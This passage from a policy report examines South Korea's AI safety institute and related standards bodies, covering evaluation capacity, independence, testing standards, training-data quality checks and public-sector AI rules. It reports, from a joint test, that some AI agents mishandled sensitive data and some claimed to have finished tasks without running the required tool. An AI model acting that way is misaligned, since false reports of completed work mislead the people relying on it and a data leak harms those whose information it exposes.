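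KT's announcement also included performance figures, including a completion rate of about 87 per cent on Tau-Square, a benchmark that tests how well a model carries out tasks through connected systems. Yun treats this as proof of accuracy and stability. The figure is useful to a buyer, but it measures ability, and the model left about one task in eight unfinished.

### Forty-two models, few results

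Korea AISI evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. In May 2026 it published the list of names and test subjects without scores. 이나연 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, reported doubts about what the institute had achieved and attributed them largely to this lack of disclosure. People in the industry suspected that the institute was reluctant to expose the gap between foreign models and Korean ones, including those from MSIT's programme to develop domestic foundation models.

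The institute began to change course on 15 June 2026, when it published a detailed report on a joint test with Singapore's safety institute. The testers gave AI agents ordinary instructions and checked whether they leaked sensitive data. Some agents did the task well but handled data badly, and some reported finishing a task when they had not run the tool it required. A buyer like the bank could use these findings if the report named the models, but it calls them A, B and C. Kim Myung-joo promised to publish as much as possible from then on unless the company refuses, and said some names would stay hidden at a company's request. A company whose model does badly has a strong incentive to use both exceptions.

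The institute has tested none of the 42 models before release. Money Today obtained this information from MSIT in August and found that Korea has no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model in advance (*Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026). In the United States, five companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, take part in pre-release tests by a centre in the Department of Commerce. Britain's institute tested an OpenAI model before launch and published the outcome. In two of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

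MSIT replied that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models, and that Korea had done so with Kanana. This reply is hard to reconcile with the British report, and it doesn't address timing. MSIT did not tell the newspaper whether it would introduce pre-release tests. Cooperation agreements may eventually allow such tests on a voluntary basis. MSIT signed one with Google DeepMind in April and one with Anthropic in June, and Korea AISI signed its own with OpenAI on 17 June. As 이나연 describes them, the agreements cover shared methods, Korean-language evaluation and red-team tests of agents, but don't promise early access.

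Even with access, the institute would have few people to do the work. 김동원 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reports figures that lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon obtained from MSIT and the institute. The evaluation office has six technical evaluators and one person who handles law and norms. The evaluators have five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run large models, and rent two of the servers from a private cloud company.

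| Country | Staff | Budget in won |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 8.9 billion |
| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | about 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31, rising to 60 in 2026 and later 200 | more than 80 billion |
| United Kingdom | about 200, over 100 of them technical | about 121.6 billion |

The staff figures aren't directly comparable, since the Korean number covers one office and the British total covers a whole institute, but the gap is still large. Forty-two models in sixteen months is more than two and a half a month, too many for a team of six to examine each in much depth. Lee's office also considers the servers too weak to thoroughly test models with trillions of parameters.

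### The argument over independence from ETRI

Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science and ICT committee, blames part of this on the institute's position inside ETRI. He argued in September 2026 that the arrangement makes it hard to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently. He wants the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act so that Korea AISI has legal independence, its own budget and control over appointments.

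Recruitment is the stronger of the two arguments for leaving ETRI. The British institute was reportedly paying up to 200 million won a year when Korea AISI opened, and a unit that can't set its own terms will struggle to compete for the same people. Leaving ETRI would do less to make the results independent. MSIT would presumably still fund the institute under the Act, and it also promotes the Korean models that the institute tests. A duty to publish results, or protection for the director against dismissal, would address that conflict more directly.

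Kim Myung-joo's published response did not address the question. Kim told 김동원 that Britain leads in evaluation, that Korea is strengthening its capacity to catch up, and that national institutes matter more as governments weigh whether to control particular models. The article includes no reply from ETRI or MSIT. In November, shortly before the institute's second anniversary, Kim told the same journalist that people with new worries about AI must have somewhere to discuss them (*김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, 2026). Providing this would add public-facing work to an institute that has six people for its technical tests.

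No amendment has changed the institute's status. None of the bills that 안 described in August would separate it from ETRI, though that survey came out before Lee made his case. On 6 November the government set out a framework for future AI legislation. According to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026), the government would use the AI Basic Act and existing laws first and write separate laws only for gaps such as defence and national security. Lee's proposal fits that approach because it would amend the Act. A separate security law could complicate matters if it gave another body the job of testing dangerous models.

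## Standards, training data and public bodies: ETRI, NIA and TTA

ETRI was working on AI standards before Korea AISI existed, in a separate Standards Research Division. Its researchers draft texts on how to test AI and judge training data. TTA's committees turn some of those drafts into Korean standards, and TTA's staff check datasets from an NIA programme. In these fields, the same body sometimes writes the rules and checks whether they are met.

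### How TTA adopts a standard

Drafts can start outside TTA. In October 2020, Jo reported in *'Core of Data Dam' Development of AI Data Quality Standard Proposal* that MSIT had written a draft on AI data quality and was about to submit it to PG1005, TTA's project group for basic AI technology. The group would collect experts' opinions, and MSIT expected adoption by June 2021. PG1005 produced a standard that year on data quality for supervised learning, probably from the same draft. ETRI also supplies drafts, and its record of one MSIT-funded project on data standards lists four Korean standards that went through PG409, another TTA group.

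TTA runs the committees, which comprised eight technical committees and 56 project groups in October 2025, according to Lee and Kim's *TTA 인공지능 기반기술 프로젝트그룹 표준화 동향 및 전략*. The groups discuss drafts, and a standards assembly adopts the finished texts twice a year. By mid-2025, PG1005 had produced 19 standards, including the trustworthiness standard of December 2023. Other groups had produced 16 more on AI, some on narrow subjects such as images of diseased flatfish.

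Lee and Kim, who both work for TTA, consider PG1005's standards fragmented. Of the 19 standards, seven define data models, six set requirements, and six cover everything else, including tests. Lee and Kim argue that future work on a subject should move from requirements through technical design to testing and certification, and that other groups should cite PG1005's standards so that TTA's standards don't duplicate or contradict one another.

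### ETRI's standard for testing AI

ETRI has been working internationally to address the shortage of test standards. It announced that ISO and IEC had established ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI system testing, on 3 November 2025. Jeon Jonghong, a principal researcher at ETRI, first proposed the specification and edited it with Stuart Reid of STA Testing Consulting, an ETRI spin-off. The work took five years and grew out of projects on medical devices that the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety supported.

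The text adapts existing software-testing standards to AI by adding two levels of testing. For the invented hiring program, data quality testing would examine the CVs on which the firm trained its model, for instance to see whether few came from women. Model testing would examine the trained model. The text also covers tests that look for bias, alter inputs to deceive the model, or check whether a model in use gets worse over time. The tester begins by listing what could go wrong and spends the most effort on the most serious risks.

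ETRI presents this as supplying the verification methods that the AI Basic Act and the European Union's AI Act require. That overstates the Korean law, since Article 30 of the AI Basic Act encourages verification without naming a method. As ETRI describes it, the text also defines types of test but not how much bias is acceptable, so a certifier or customer would still have to set that limit.

The translation of 신뢰성 is a problem here too. ETRI's English announcement calls this a standard for "safety and reliability", but Jeon (2024), in *Standardization Trends on Safety and Trustworthiness Technology for Advanced AI*, distinguishes reliability from trustworthiness. Following ISO usage, he defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way" and reliability as maintaining a specified function under given conditions. Reliability is one of 46 characteristics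 of trustworthiness on the international committee's list. TTA's 2023 standard has twelve characteristics, so a result under one scheme won't correspond exactly to a result under the other.

No public record shows that TTA has adopted TS 42119-2 or uses it in its tests. TTA has adopted international texts before, since at least three of PG1005's 19 standards carry the numbers of International Telecommunication Union recommendations. But Lee and Kim's list ends before TS 42119-2 was published, and ETRI mentions neither a role for TTA in writing it nor any Korean adoption since. TTA's testers may well know the text, because few people in Korea do this work, but that is a guess.

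### Red teams, a label and PG507

ETRI is also editing ISO/IEC 42119-7, on red-team testing. Work began in March 2025, and ETRI aims to finish in December 2027. Asan Medical Center in Seoul is helping to develop a version for healthcare. Asia Economy's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* reports that ETRI has formed a consortium for this work with STA, Naver, Upstage, Selectstar, KT and LG AI Research. The article does not list TTA as a partner.

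Several of these companies build the models that a red team would attack. They know where models fail, so leaving them out would make the standard worse, but they also have an interest in a test they can pass. Kakao's part in AssurAI raised the same problem. It is probably less serious here, because ISO and IEC need agreement from other countries and because the text sets out a method, which a company can't memorise like a list of questions.

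ETRI's other proposal, the Trustworthiness Fact Label, is closer to TTA's business. The label would show consumers how trustworthy an AI system is, much as a nutrition label shows what is in food. A company could fill it in itself, or an outside body could verify and certify the contents. That body might be TTA, in which case a firm might wonder why it needed both a verified label and a CAT certificate. The label would at least let a buyer compare two certified products. ETRI has not published a plan to join the two schemes, and TTA has not committed to the label in any of its documents.

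Meanwhile TTA has set up PG507, a project group for AI security. According to Digital Today's *TTA sets up dedicated project group for AI security standardisation*, the group will cover the protection of AI systems and personal data, security evaluation, and the security of generative and agentic AI. It will consider threats such as model theft and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. Red teams try many of the same attacks, so PG507 could produce a Korean method for testing for them before ETRI finishes the international one. TTA says the group will cooperate with international bodies, which may prevent conflict between the two methods, but it has not said how PG507 will use ETRI's draft.

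### NIA's datasets and TTA's checks

NIA and TTA have worked together for longer, and their work is better documented. NIA runs AI Hub, a website where Korean companies, researchers and students can download state-funded training data. MSIT spent more than 1.6 trillion won on 908 datasets between 2017 and 2024. The contractors who build the datasets have to follow a quality guideline published by NIA.

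TTA has taken part since at least 2019. Its guidebook on building datasets, *인공지능 데이터셋 구축 가이드북*, covers that year's ten datasets, including handwriting, X-ray images of dangerous objects and a large Korean–English text collection. TTA described its role as both standardising the building guidelines and verifying quality, with support from MSIT and NIA.

By 2023 the work had clearer stages. Asia Economy's *Bituen Completes Quality Inspection of AI Training Data* describes a contractor that managed quality for three consortia. The company drew up quality plans and inspected each stage. It compared data structures, value ranges and formats with NIA's guideline, then supported the consortia through TTA's verification. Private companies also do some of the later checking. Alchera, for example, planned to check the meaning of the labels in 31 datasets, according to Venture Square's *Alchera Performs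 Quality Verification of Large-Scale AI Training Data*.

Verification covers three properties. Park, Lee and colleagues, in *ISO/IEC 5259 데이터품질특성에 기반한 반정형 및 비정형 데이터 품질검증 적용 사례*, explain them and compare them with the international data-quality standard:

- Statistical diversity concerns how the data spread across categories.
- Accuracy has a syntactic part, which asks whether an entry has the right format, and a semantic part, which asks whether it is correct.
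- Validity concerns whether the data do their job. Under AI Hub's rules, a checker trains a model on the data and looks at how well it performs.

Park and colleagues, all from TTA, then scored three datasets using measures from the international standard. Each score is the percentage of entries without errors.

| Dataset | Completeness | Syntactic accuracy | Semantic accuracy | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
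| Home-training devices | 100 | 100 | 100 | not scored |
| Hashtags and chat messages | 99.45 | 99.99 | 93.29 | not scored |
| Food images | 100 | 99.99 | 94.97 | 99.71 |

Almost every food image has a label in the right format, which is syntactic accuracy, but about one entry in twenty fails the semantic check. Software can find a malformed label in seconds, but it usually takes a person to notice that a photograph shows the wrong soup. A contractor who reports only syntactic accuracy can therefore make a mediocre dataset look nearly perfect.

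Park and colleagues give no pass mark, so readers can't tell whether 93 per cent would be good enough for AI Hub. They also left out properties that need human judgement or that they couldn't measure with their sample data. The seven properties they measured don't include representativeness, which is how well the data match the population they stand for. A hiring dataset could score well on all seven and still contain hardly any applicants over fifty.

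Ha Suwook of ETRI led the project for the first part of ISO/IEC 5259, the international standard in this comparison. That part sets out the terms and the overall approach. Park and colleagues used a draft of the second part, which covers measures. They found that AI Hub's tests for diversity and accuracy match the standard, although AI Hub treats balance, diversity and similarity as one property. This comparison is the clearest link between ETRI's standards and TTA's daily work, but TTA's staff made it, and it doesn't establish that NIA requires contractors to follow ISO/IEC 5259.

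### Two joint projects

Staff from TTA's data quality team and NIA's data project team have also written about verification together. In *A Method and Application Case of Quality Verification of Global Benchmarking Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked a set of questions for testing whether language models understand Vietnamese norms and culture. They used software to measure the format, the mix of topics and the amount of duplication. Reviewers judged whether each question reflected Vietnamese life, whether its answer fitted, and whether the grammar was correct. Kim, Lee and colleagues concluded that no quality standard yet exists for data that span many cultures.

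In 2026 NIA and TTA took on a much larger job, preparing data from MSIT's project to develop Korean foundation models for release. After the first stage, the five participating teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, had to hand over all the data they had acquired with the project's data budget. NIA and TTA checked its quality, looked for personal data and harmful content, and removed material with restrictive licences. *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모* (최, 2026) reports that MSIT and NIA opened 29 of the resulting datasets on AI Hub on 27 August. They hold about 1.56 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

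Nobody can read that much text, so NIA and TTA must have relied heavily on software and samples. They have not published error rates or said which of them made which checks. Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026) advises companies to check the terms of each dataset themselves despite the screening. The firm also says that teams had to open at least half of their data. Four teams opened all their data that passed the screening, while LG AI Research released a statistical selection.

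No formal agreement between NIA and TTA on this work is public. In the foundation-model project, the duty to hand over data came from the conditions in the project notice. The earlier cooperation took place through MSIT's programmes. These arrangements seem to have worked well enough, but outsiders cannot tell which body should be held responsible for a bad dataset.

### What the auditors found

The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, published its findings on public AI training datasets on 12 August 2026, two weeks before the new release. According to MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026), some datasets were difficult or impossible to use because of annotation errors or mismatched files. Agencies had also duplicated one another's work. For example, the privacy regulator had built a set of 1,000 mouth images, all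 of which had a similar training subject to part of an MSIT dataset.

This does not prove that TTA's checks failed, because the auditors looked at several ministries and agencies, and the worst datasets may never have reached TTA. The OECD's *Audit Reveals Poor Quality and Management of South Korean Public AI Training Data* (2026) lists a lack of third-party verification among the problems, which would fit that explanation, but it is a machine-written summary that doesn't identify the datasets. TTA's share of the 908 datasets is also undocumented. If TTA did pass some of the unusable ones, its measures or its pass marks need improvement.

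The auditors told MSIT to coordinate projects beforehand and strengthen common quality standards, and told NIA to maintain datasets better once they were finished. Neither body should have been surprised, because the lawmaker Hong Seok-jun had raised similar problems in Asia Economy's *[2021 National Audit] Hong Seok-jun "Poor Operation of Data Dam* (2021). He complained that many datasets had gone two or three years without an update and that part-timers with an hour or two of training had labelled the data, and he called for better coordination between agencies. Some repair work has been done. Alchera reports redesigning old AI Hub data for newer models under an NIA project. MSIT also promised in August to verify the foundation-model project's next batch before opening it. A public plan for the datasets that the auditors criticised would be more useful.

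### Guidance for public bodies

NIA supports digital government, but most of the recent rules on how officials use AI come from the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. The ministry administers a law on AI- and data-based administration that took effect on 28 August 2026 and is separate from the AI Basic Act. Under this law, a public body that uses AI to make a decision bears final responsibility for that decision.

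*행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도…AI 서비스 관리·공개기준 마련* (강, 2026) describes how the Interior Ministry is carrying out the law. A June 2026 guide for agencies covers planning, budgeting, contracting, building and operating an AI service. An ethics standard followed in October. By the end of December, 1,091 public bodies are due to disclose which AI services they use, including the names of the models.

The ethics standard deals mainly with decisions that affect people's rights, such as who receives welfare or a permit. 김지나 (2026) reported in *공공 AI가 복지·인허가 판단해도 최종 책임은 '사람'…윤리기준 확정* that a person must make the final judgement and answer for it. Agencies also need a way for staff to review and overrule the AI, and a way to help people harmed by its errors. The National Assembly Research Service had wanted the law itself to guarantee human review and a right to appeal, 이나연 reported in August. The Service also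 criticised the law for requiring training data of "appropriate" quality without defining the word, and proposed that the Interior Minister issue a detailed standard. The minister would then join NIA and TTA's committees in writing data-quality rules.

NIA's documented role is in the impact assessment under the AI Basic Act. In November, the Interior Ministry was still preparing a separate assessment for public bodies. The Research Service thinks this second assessment has exemptions that are too wide, and that it focuses too much on the period before an agency starts using a system and too little on errors afterwards.

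NIA would struggle to take on much more work. 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토*, reported that all eight NIA employees who handle high-impact AI also have other duties. Their high-impact AI work includes advising companies and supporting impact assessments. Kim Hyung-chul, NIA's president, told the National Assembly in October that he would consider adding staff.

### The ethics mark and the Gyeonggi certificate

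Besides advising, NIA issues the mark that the Korea Institute for Advancement of Technology (KIAT) received in October 2026. 이승호 reported that NIA has run the scheme since 2024 and opened it to public institutions this year. KIAT wrote internal rules on AI, adopted five ethics principles in September and trained all its staff.

The requirements look light. According to 진 (2026), in *앵커노드, NIA 'AI 윤리 확인마크' 획득…전 임직원 교육 실시*, applicants must have ethics principles, complete training and meet certain other criteria. Anchornode, which makes AI tools for game artists, qualified by adopting principles that NIA itself had written and training everyone, including its chief executive. The scheme probably does some good, because training reaches people who would never open a policy document. But nobody has reported that NIA tests an applicant's AI or returns later to see whether staff follow the rules.

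TTA looked more closely at Gyeonggi Province, which it certified in May 2026. The province has a committee that deliberates on AI, a bureau that coordinates its use and offices that carry out the policy. Digital Today reported that TTA examined five areas: decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance, and risk management. TTA used an international standard, ISO/IEC 38507:2022, which offers guidance to the people who govern an organisation but doesn't set requirements for an auditor to check. TTA therefore had to decide for itself what counted as a pass, and the announcement doesn't explain how it did so.

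Both schemes are already in use in Gyeonggi. 이도원 (2026) reports in *경기콘텐츠진흥원, '인공지능 윤리 확인 마크' 획득...도내 지방 공공기관 최초* that in September the province's content agency became the first of its local public institutions to receive NIA's mark. The agency had trained all its staff and, earlier in the year, set up an AI committee under its president. A resident could easily confuse the agency's mark with the province's certificate, although TTA reviewed how a whole administration makes decisions, while NIA's published conditions are mostly about principles and training.

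Advice should be kept separate from assessment, and neither body has publicly drawn a clear line between the two. When TTA announced the Gyeonggi certificate, its chairman, Son Seung-hyun, also promised to help public institutions build AI management systems that meet international standards. If TTA helps an agency design its system and then certifies it, TTA is assessing its own work. There is no evidence that this happened in Gyeonggi. Certifiers in other fields commonly bar anyone who advised a client from assessing it, and TTA could publish such a rule for its governance certificates before many more agencies apply.
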